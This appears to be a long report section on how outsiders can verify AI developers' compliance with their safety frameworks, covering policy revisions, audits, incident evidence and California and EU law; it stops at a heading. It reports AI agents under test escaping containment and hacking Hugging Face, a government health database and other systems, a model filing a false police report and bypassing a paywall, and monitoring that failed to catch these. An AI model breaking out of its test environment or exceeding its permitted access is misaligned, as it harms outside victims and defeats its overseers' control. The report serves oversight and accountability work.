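Softer goals can still direct a company's work. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording and target date of each former goal. One was to build an internal system at least as good at finding ways around Anthropic's safeguards as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic finished this in October 2026, almost three months early. It had been moderately confident of reaching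 the goal when it chose it, so this is weaker evidence of how it would treat a promise that threatened its business. The goal was still specific, with a date and a test of success, which many firmer-sounding commitments lack.

Revision becomes more worrying when several developers' promises depend on what their competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable ones, and Google DeepMind's lets it consider how much risk its model adds to what competitors already pose. If one company lowers its standard, the others may lower theirs without breaking any promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns of this, but also cites the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, which argues that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. An agreement among developers, or a law binding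 them all, would address both concerns.

Until then, the revision procedure matters a great deal. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new text no later than the day it takes effect, so it can change a rule and rely on the change the same day. A rule that looser terms apply only to models whose training starts after the change would prevent this. It would also let a developer correct mistakes, since the developer could drop a requirement that had become pointless when it trained its next model.

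### Finding the text that applied

Anyone checking a developer's conduct has to find the version of its safety framework in force on the date of each decision. Zhu warns that an auditor who works only from the current text treats every unannounced change as the baseline. Such an auditor would miss a broken promise that the developer had since deleted. An auditor could also wrongly apply a later commitment to earlier conduct. For example, Anthropic had no duty to publish Risk Reports in 2025, so their absence that year was not a breach.

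Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how much can change:

| Version | In force from | Threshold for automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Two levels: automating entry-level research, and dramatically accelerating progress |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Includes AI fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
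| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Makes clear that overall progress must double, not just researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Makes clear that steady or slowing progress does not count, however much AI contributes |

Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools, but the tools kept it from slowing. They would have doubled the speed of progress relative to what it would otherwise have been, but progress would be no faster than before. This does not cross the threshold under version 3.4, because Anthropic wants to detect a trend that accelerates itself. Under the previous version, someone could have argued that it did.

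METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Version 3.4 had taken effect a week before that date. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen in current ones. The current wording allows this because it covers progress that Anthropic either observes or expects.

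One model can fall under several versions of a developer's framework. If Anthropic had started training a model in January 2026, begun using it internally in March and released it in early May, version 2.2 would have applied to the training, version 3.0 to the internal use and version 3.2 to the release. A checker should also note how recently the developer changed the relevant rule, because compliance with a week-old rule is poor evidence that the rule constrained anyone.

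A version number does not always identify a single text. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced under the same label or at the same address. Most of the changes were trivial, but in early 2025 Meta altered the scope of its whole framework this way. The original covered models that would match or exceed the most capable existing ones, and the replacement covered only those that would exceed them. Two people citing version 1.1 could therefore disagree about whether it applied to a given model. Checkers need to save their own dated copy of each file.

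Anthropic's separate compliance document, which now contains its commitments on security testing, went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. When Zhu collected the texts, the first three versions were no longer on the website that hosts the document. The changelog lists revised risk tiers in March and revised thresholds in June, but an outsider checking a decision from that spring cannot read the rules that applied to it.

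## Comparing developers' conduct with their frameworks from public evidence

When a developer releases a model, outsiders learn the date, can test the product and can usually read a system card, the safety report that most leading developers publish with a model. In 2026 they also gained many incident reports, some from developers and some from organisations that the developers' AI agents had broken into. With this material, an outsider can often show that a developer followed a procedure, and sometimes that it missed a requirement. Showing that a safety framework changed a decision takes much rarer evidence:

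| Evidence | What it shows about compliance | What it shows about constraint |
|---|---|---|
| A company's statement that it follows its framework | Very little | Nothing |
| A system card or risk report | The company carried out a procedure by a certain date | Little, since it might have done so anyway |
| An outsider's test of a public model | Whether a safeguard works on the day of the test | Little, for the same reason |
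| A company's admission, or a victim's report of an incident | A missed requirement or a failed safeguard | Little on its own |
| Safeguards that turn away paying customers | The company applied a rule | Some, because the rule cost it money |
| A costly delay or refusal, with dated records that tie it to the framework | The company obeyed a rule it had reason to break | A great deal |

### Scoring the promises to the White House

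In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing models, protecting model weights and reporting on safety. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies. A company got a point for each yes, which had to be supported by its own public documents up to the end of 2024. News reports, leaks and outside analyses did not count.

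OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which joined a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The average was 53%.

Companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results section, but only 17% fits the company scores it describes. Companies did next worst on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with an average of 34%.

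The highest average score, 92% for marking AI-generated audio and images, is inflated. Half of the companies made no models that produce audio or images, and most of them received full scores because they had no such content to mark. A coder checking a rule case by case would label these companies "not triggered" and exclude them, which lowers the average to 84%.

These scores measure disclosure better than they measure conduct. A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate document. The companies had promised to publish information under just one of the eight commitments. A company with excellent security would score zero on security if it didn't discuss its practices publicly. Some of that secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a company guards its weights would help someone trying to steal them. But for each of the three security questions, at least one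 company had published enough to earn the point, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

A point is also weak evidence about conduct, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a relevant step even if the company also did things that worked against it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

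The wording of the commitments also made scoring difficult. Two of the researchers scored every case separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76%, before the whole team settled the rest. The team does not report Cohen's kappa, but it would be about 0.51 if both scorers gave points about as often as points appear in the final scores.

In the study, the companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, this is the screening that von Stein described among countries joining the IMF rule, and a high score is weak evidence that the commitment changed a company's behavior. Every company got the point for reporting what its models can do, but companies also have a marketing reason to do that. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies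 publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify what they did differently because of it.

### Whether the model on sale is the one the company tested

A system card describes a model at one moment, but developers keep changing their products after release. They may retrain the model, rewrite its hidden instructions or adjust the filters that block dangerous requests. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) call a change silent if it materially affects what users see and the provider does not disclose it. They asked whether outsiders could detect unannounced changes to the models themselves, whereas Zhu had counted those made to developers' policies.

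Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that sell access to their own models, using 29 questions on topics such as version numbers, changelogs and safety reports. The companies averaged 44% of the available points. Meta scored lowest with 22%, while OpenAI and Cohere each earned just over 62%. They also used four questions to assess the documentation of seven hosts, which run other companies' models on their own computers. Six of the seven hosts satisfied three of the four questions.

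All nine developers date or number their model versions, and seven publish numerical safety results. But only Anthropic named the exact version it had tested, and some of its results were the highest across several internal versions. None of the developers gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they are using is the one in the safety report.

OpenAI's forty-page system card for GPT-5 gives detailed safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", which are names for product lines. Customers connect to dated versions, such as one from 7 August 2025, and the card doesn't specify which of these produced the scores. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used a single model name for ten successive releases in nineteen months, but it listed them publicly, so a careful customer could follow them. Eight of the nine developers keep a changelog, but only three or four (the paper gives both figures)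 use it to record changes in how an existing model behaves.

The missing link between a test result and the exact model tested is technically possible to provide. Replicate, one of the hosts, labels each model with a code computed from its contents, so a tester can later confirm that the model has not changed.

Abraham and Bucknall measured whether outsiders could tell if a company had secretly made a dangerous change. They did not look for actual cases. One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked the evidence behind the scores but did not rescore the companies, so agreement between coders was not measured.

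Their findings matter for safety frameworks because many of the safeguards developers promise are outside the model. An outsider who finds in May that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons work cannot conclude that they worked in March. Weekly testing would help, but six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking in their terms of service, either explicitly or through broad bans on competing uses. xAI is one of the six, so a rival could have broken its terms by testing whether it kept its old promise about dishonesty. Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to protect people who test models in good faith, and developers to log changes to filters and hidden instructions within a fixed period.

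### Admitted lapses and alleged breaches

Anthropic has disclosed lapses that nobody else could have found, including tests it finished three days late in 2024 and tests that were not designed to show the required safety margin. The clauses were specific and Anthropic confirmed the facts, so a coder can confidently mark both clauses as broken. Anthropic said the lapses posed minimal risk.

An admission like this shows that someone inside the company checks its conduct against the text. It also distorts comparisons, because a developer that looks for its own lapses and publishes them will have a worse public record than one that never looks. Admitting a small lapse does a company little harm, so Anthropic's admission that it was three days late is weak evidence that it would disclose a serious breach.

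Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the model card, its name for a system card, about three weeks later. Anyone can check these dates. The relevant promise was the White House commitment to publish reports on significant new public releases, the only one of the eight commitments that required publication. Google replied that the release was experimental and that it had tested the model beforehand. But the public could already use the model, and calling the release experimental did not change the risk to them.

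The commitment set no deadline, so Google arguably fulfilled it late rather than broke it. A yes-or-no score like the one Wang and colleagues used would give Google the same point whether it published the card on the day of release or three weeks later.

The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, is harder to settle. It was the first model OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that a High rating also required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

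In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reported that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it required the extra safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, a reading OpenAI had explained in the system card. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an older, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and argued that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

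Two careful coders could agree on every fact and still reach different verdicts, depending on how they read the rule. OpenAI broke it under the Midas Project's reading, but under OpenAI's own reading the rule was never triggered, as long as the substitute tests were good enough. The timing counts against OpenAI, because it published its narrower reading together with the first model that would have failed under the wider one.

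The same release nevertheless contains some evidence that the framework constrained OpenAI. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level but was applying the associated safeguards anyway. According to Fortune (2026), these included automated monitoring and limiting advanced functions to trusted users. A company loses some business by vetting users. But a High rating also advertises how capable a model is, and OpenAI might have added the same controls without a framework, to avoid blame for an attack.

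### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, but only inside the test. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

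This is much better evidence about safeguards than a system card, because the victim was independent and had its own records. It shows that OpenAI's containment failed and its monitoring did not catch the failure in time. OpenAI largely conceded the second point when it wrote that the incident showed a need for stronger monitoring during internal testing. The weakness may be common. According to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026), METR has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

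To count a failed safeguard as a breach of a framework, a coder would have to find a clause in which OpenAI promised that safeguard for models under test. Many framework promises concern released models instead.

OpenAI's framework has a level above High, called Critical, at which the company must have certain safeguards in place before it continues development. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Fortune (2026) that "it looks awfully like" the model had met the Critical criteria for cybersecurity, and the founder of the Midas Project agreed. In the framework's April 2025 version, however, Critical means roughly that a model can, without human help, break into many well-defended critical systems or carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets. A break-in at a real company is stronger evidence of such ability than any benchmark, but with only one victim,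 OpenAI could still dispute whether the model meets the "many" and "well-defended" conditions.

More incidents came to light over the following months. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four nonprofits filed against five developers on 12 November, lists several. OpenAI's agents tried to hack a university's digital library and got into an Australian government health database. An Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and another bypassed a paywall to reach vote-count data from the state of Georgia.

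The Australian case involved the longest known delay. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent entered the database in June, but the government did not find out until September. Public reports do not show when OpenAI learned of the intrusion, so the delay could reflect slow detection, slow disclosure or both. To tell these apart, a coder would need the date the company first learned of each incident, which companies seldom publish.

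Anthropic disclosed four break-ins between 30 July and 9 September, all by Claude models during cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. In its own published assessment, it judged the models' behaviour to be misaligned. A company has little to gain from that judgement, which makes it more credible. But Anthropic chose the cases and wrote the account. The number of incidents it has disclosed also cannot show whether it had fewer than OpenAI or searched less thoroughly.

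### California's suit against OpenAI

California's suit does not clearly allege that OpenAI broke its published framework. Attorney General Rob Bonta brought it under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, rather than SB 53, the law that makes developers liable for violating their own frameworks. In the opening pages of the complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but doesn't name the Preparedness Framework. The phrase could refer to the framework or to unpublished rules for running tests.

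The allegation that OpenAI misled the public may be more useful to an outside observer, because to prove it the state will have to compare what OpenAI said with what it did. According to Bonta, OpenAI assured people that it ran these experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI could lose on this point even if it kept every promise in its framework, since it also made assurances elsewhere.

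The complaint is one side's account, and no court has ruled on it. According to Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*, OpenAI says it published technical reports, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, and it objects to being singled out.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state counts 27 publicly disclosed incidents, according to Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026). If both figures refer to the same kind of event, about a third had been disclosed to the public. The figures may not be comparable, because one disclosed incident could involve several losses of control, and some losses may have been trivial.

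An observer who coded OpenAI's incidents from its public reports in October would therefore have started from a badly incomplete list, with no way of knowing how much was missing. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. If the case proceeds, a court could order the company to hand over more. The two lawsuits over Anthropic's Pentagon contract made negotiating emails public in the same way.

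### Delays and refusals

A developer that holds back a finished model loses revenue and perhaps customers. Few such cases are known, and it is hard to link them to a framework.

In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed the release of a model that anyone would be able to download, saying it needed more safety tests. OpenAI released it on 5 August, after testing whether attackers could retrain it to reach the High level in the company's Preparedness Framework. The caution made sense, because a company cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. But OpenAI had already postponed the model in June, for reasons unrelated to safety. Without the internal schedule, outsiders can't tell how much of the second delay the tests caused.

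Anthropic's pause in releasing new advanced models, which began in late November 2026, probably cost more. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had amended its registration statement on 10 November, so it had strong reasons to show investors its best products.

The cost of the pause makes it likely that Anthropic was worried, but does not show that its framework caused the pause. Anthropic might have paused because its policy required a delay, or because it had promised to "strongly consider" a pause in other cases. It was also under outside pressure, since the nonprofits had sued it that month and California had sued its main rival. A release plan from October and the record of the decision to drop it would be strong evidence of which of these mattered.

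Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use was also costly, but those limits came from its contracts and usage terms, not its safety framework.

### Models that never leave the company

Internal use is the largest gap in the public evidence. Developers use their newest models internally for research and programming before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. Outsiders have no release date for such a model and usually no system card, and it has no customers who might notice faults.

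Some of the greatest risks may also lie there. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while it trains and experiments with its models, and that the models it is developing are "drastically more advanced" than those on the market. If so, the models that outsiders can test are weaker and have more safeguards than the internal ones, so good results on a public model would reveal little about the internal models.

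Incident reports give a partial view that overrepresents failures affecting other organisations' computers. Hugging Face could report the attack on its systems because it was the target. According to the complaint, swarms of OpenAI's agents also compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator access to critical systems, which no outside victim could have reported.

Public evidence can also miss good conduct. If a developer stopped training a model because it had crossed a capability threshold, or kept its own researchers from using one until security improved, the public might not learn of either decision. A count based on releases would leave out these cases, which would be some of the best examples of a framework constraining a developer.

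The July break-in did not trigger any disclosure rule, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training. It had lobbied against the law a year earlier, and one expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors. Asking for a law requires little of a company, and OpenAI could have published the same information about its own internal models without waiting for one.

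Anthropic has partly done this by setting a 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis of a riskier internal model. Even that promise would be hard for an outsider to check, because Anthropic decides whether the risks are significantly greater and nobody outside the company knows when the 30 days began.

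## Audits, legal duties and insider reports

An examiner with access to Anthropic's files could check when staff first used a new model and determine whether the company met its 30-day deadline for analysing the risks. The examiner could also see which models the company never released and which launch plans it dropped, and ask staff why. This kind of evidence helps show whether a framework constrained a company's decisions.

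A developer can invite an examiner in, a government can demand documents, or an employee can report what they have seen. All three methods are at an early stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that most risk management was still voluntary and that external assessments of compliance remained limited.

### How a compliance review works

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sets out how an outsider could check whether a developer follows its own framework. It distinguishes this compliance review from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework would keep the risk low enough if followed. By May 2025 Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission compliance reviews, but no developer appears to have published a full report of one.

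The developer first has to choose a reviewer. Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of firm and find that none has all the necessary skills. The four largest accounting firms have long experience of checking compliance and guarding secrets, but know little about the most advanced AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR know the models well but had never done a compliance review when the paper came out. Law firms are good at interviewing people, and legal privilege can protect their findings from disclosure, though this helps the company more than the public. Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing an accounting firm with an evaluator.

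The two sides then agree on what the reviewer may see. Homewood and colleagues sort the possible sources into four tiers:

| Tier | Examples | What the reviewer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, interviews with executives | Who is supposed to decide |
| Procedural | Internal reports, approval emails, interviews with people who run a process | Whether the process exists and left a trail |
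| Operational | Staff interviews, meetings, messages, watching a task from start to finish | How people work in practice |
| Technical | Test results, system logs, the reviewer's own tests | Whether the safeguards work |

A reviewer who saw only the structural sources would learn little beyond the declared policy. Decoupling would show up mainly in the operational sources, because they record daily work.

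The reviewer could grade the company by marking each promise in its framework directly, either as pass or fail or on a scale. This takes little work, but a vague promise covers so much conduct that almost any company would pass. Alternatively, the company, or a firm it pays, could translate each promise into specific controls before the review, and the reviewer would then test a random selection of them. For a promise to keep a safety case (the structured argument that a model is safe) accurate after release, Homewood and colleagues give controls that include naming two people to monitor it and holding a meeting about it after each release. Setting the controls in advance has the same advantage as deciding what counts as evidence before looking at conduct, but whoever writes them could choose controls the company already meets.

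A small sample can also miss gaps. If 5 of a company's 100 controls were missing, a reviewer who tested 10 at random would have a 58% chance of finding nothing wrong. The reviewer would need to test 45 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing control.

After the review, the company decides what to publish, from nothing to a detailed report with planned corrections. It also decides whether a bad result delays anything. Homewood and colleagues discuss when to hold reviews. Annual reviews give staff time to improve their behaviour just before the reviewer arrives. Reviews tied to a release come at the riskiest moment, but companies are likely to resist them because they could delay a launch.

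In the least demanding version that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm reads high-level documents and grades the framework as written. The company announces that the review took place, and no result can delay a release. They consider this a realistic first step, but it would also come close to the ritual Power warned about, because the company would gain credit from the announcement while outsiders learned almost nothing. In the most thorough version, reviewers use all four tiers of sources, the company publishes a summary, and failures in key areas delay certain releases or training. Under either version, a company could say that an independent party had reviewed its compliance.

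### Cost, leaks and independence

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to audits for the largest developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates with "very high uncertainty" that a limited audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a deeper one lasting several months $1 million or more. Either sum is small compared with the value of Anthropic's Pentagon agreement. Staff time may matter more, since the people who can answer an auditor's questions are often busy preparing the next release.

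Leaks are a more serious worry. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That is only about a dozen a year across many companies, but a single theft of a leading model's weights could do lasting damage. A company can reduce the risk by having reviewers read documents in a supervised room, logging every file they open and giving each reviewer only part of the material. Most questions about compliance concern dates, approvals and test results, which a reviewer can check without access to the weights.

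Independence is harder to secure, because the company usually chooses and pays the reviewer. Brundage and colleagues cite the Enron and Wirecard accounting scandals as warnings of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. They would also require someone other than the audited company to pay for the most demanding audits.

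The field is still small, so the people proposing the rules may benefit from them. Brundage, once OpenAI's policy chief, founded AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, it had raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of leading AI companies. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models or could be hired to do so. Their arguments may still be right, but outsiders should want someone else to decide whether the auditors are good enough. Brundage and colleagues agree, and propose a body that would audit the auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones.

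### Four levels of assurance

An audit can mean anything from a few weeks of testing to permanent inspection. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four levels, so that readers of an audit know how much it could have missed:

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could find | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months on one system, relying heavily on the company's statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in the documents | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed systems |
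| 2, moderate | Months, with internal records, samples of logs and staff interviews | Careless work, selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment |
| 3, high | Several years, with access to any system or decision | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4, very high | Continuous, with several teams and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating |

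Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. The step from level 1 to level 2 matters most for checking whether a company follows its safety framework. In their example of a level 2 finding, auditors "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". Level 1 auditors could hardly confirm this, because they would rely mostly on what the company told them.

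They also want auditors to examine the whole company. An auditor may correctly judge a company's best-known product safe but miss a riskier model that only staff use, or a filter that engineers loosened the week after the tests. At level 2, auditors would confirm that the model they examined is the one customers get. Abraham and Bucknall found that outsiders could not confirm this from public documents.

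Staff interviews may reveal less at AI companies than elsewhere, because AI now writes most of their code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose that independent examiners ask the people responsible for a piece of research to explain it without AI help. If they could not, work on it would stop until they could. They note that Anthropic and OpenAI are certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but that the audit for it checks whether management processes exist, not whether staff understand the work. Compliance reviewers will face a similar difficulty. If an AI agent drafted a risk assessment and a manager approved it after a minute, the file would contain a signed approval but little evidence that anyone had made a judgement.

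### What METR found at Anthropic

The reviews completed so far mostly examine a developer's argument that its models are safe, rather than its compliance with its framework, but they still give an idea of what access adds. In spring 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research.

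Anthropic had based its claim mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Its report said none of them believed the model met the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. As Anthropic had disclosed elsewhere, five had at first answered differently, and the company had contacted them to clarify. METR received the survey questions and summaries of those conversations, and learned that one of the five had never directly said the model fell short. The report's statement was therefore inaccurate, and METR expected Anthropic to correct it.

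Another flaw in the questions was that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who saw a 40% chance would have ticked the same box as one who saw no chance. METR found significant problems with the reasoning behind three of the five claims it graded. It agreed that the overall risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use with no credible reports of such automation.

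METR's confidentiality agreement allowed Anthropic to veto publication, but Anthropic did not use the veto and redacted nothing. Anthropic had let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so a veto would have been conspicuous. METR says it wants to limit the company's control to redactions in future.

METR shared the final versions of its review with Anthropic on 27 April, months after Opus 4.6 was released, so the review could correct the company's reasoning but could not have changed the release. Brundage and colleagues provide better evidence that testing before release changes products, citing cases in which government institutes in Britain and the United States found problems that developers fixed before launch.

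Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets a goal of having independent outsiders review the company's Risk Reports. Since version 3.2, Anthropic has also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request these reviews and approve the reviewer. This gives someone other than the company's managers a say, though the trust is still part of Anthropic's governance.

### Auditors by New Year's Eve

Audits may soon become more common. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leading AI companies agreed on voluntary safety standards that include independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

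The accord had no dates at first, but in December its six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor.

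Desai, the head of an audit firm, asked who would audit the auditors (*Schellman CEO*, 2026). The firm sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from strict accreditation, but the question is fair because companies free to choose their auditor can choose a lenient one.

A board review also needs someone with the power to act on it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of its executives. If no such body exists, the people who wanted the release would still decide what to do about any serious breach an audit found.

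### What California and the European Union require

Some of these promises now have legal force. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the idea behind California's SB 53 as letting companies design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar approaches.

SB 53, as California passed it in September 2025, applies most of its duties to developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The main duties compare as follows:

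| Subject | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish one and follow it | Write one, follow it and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy |
| Changes | Publish the new text and justify material changes within 30 days | Keep a changelog saying how and why the text changed, and send updates to the AI Office within five business days |
| Yearly check | Review the framework and update it if appropriate | Assess whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it |
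| Incidents | Report critical ones within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report serious ones within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Of these duties, the European yearly assessment is the closest to a compulsory compliance review. The company has to record each failure to follow its framework, and the reasons. But the company does the assessment itself, so the result depends on how thoroughly it looks for failures.

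California requires companies to justify changes to their policies, but a company can justify a revision in general terms without listing what it changed. A regulator with both versions could look for unannounced changes itself, as Zhu did.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company follows its framework, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. A company that breaks a vague rule in its framework may escape a penalty by interpreting the rule in its own way, but it risks violating this ban if it then assures the public that it complied.

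The duty to report incidents has a large gap. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, although the law also covers some other cases, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A break-in that causes no physical harm may fall outside the definition, which helps explain why OpenAI did not have to report the July attack on Hugging Face. Developers must still send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries, which are not public, cover the models the public knows least about.

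The maximum penalty of $1 million is small for companies of this size. It is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that brings in $500 million, and about what Brundage and colleagues expect one level 2 audit to cost. Fines for several violations would add up, and a company officially found to have broken its safety promises might lose more money from departing customers and lawsuits than from the fine.

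No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026. The Midas Project has alleged violations by OpenAI more than once. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that in September the group accused OpenAI of failing to publish promised risk assessments, including for loss of control, for its latest models. Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, and the state's November suit against OpenAI relied on older statutes. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026 and does not appear to have used it yet.

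The lack of penalties is weak evidence of compliance, because the laws are new and investigations take time. It also means no court has yet decided what "following" a framework requires when the text is ambiguous.

### Reports from employees

A reviewer or regulator has to know what to ask for, but an employee may already know that managers overruled a safety team or that someone repeated a failed test until it passed.

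SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not retaliate against these employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An engineer outside safety work who notices a problem may not have the same protection.

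Legal protection removes only some of the reasons for silence. Homewood and colleagues list other reasons, including fear of colleagues' reactions, the belief that nothing will change, and the wish to keep a high salary. They also cite research in which groups behaved dishonestly when everyone shared the reward. This is a concern at companies whose staff own shares and are waiting for a launch. Private interviews would help, since employees sometimes tell reviewers what they have not told their managers.

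In February 2026, Anthropic expanded its policy for reporting breaches of its framework to include a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation. This is useful because many problems start as doubts. When Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in 2024, it found that teams had replaced some specified tests with others they thought better, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. The people running those tests probably knew both facts long before the review. Anthropic concluded that it needed a better process for tracking compliance.

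One employee's account can be wrong. Vaughan's work on NASA suggests that a person in a large organisation sees only a small part of it. An employee who lost an argument may also describe it unfairly. An insider's report is most valuable when it points to a document that someone else can obtain.

### What military oversight suggests for developers

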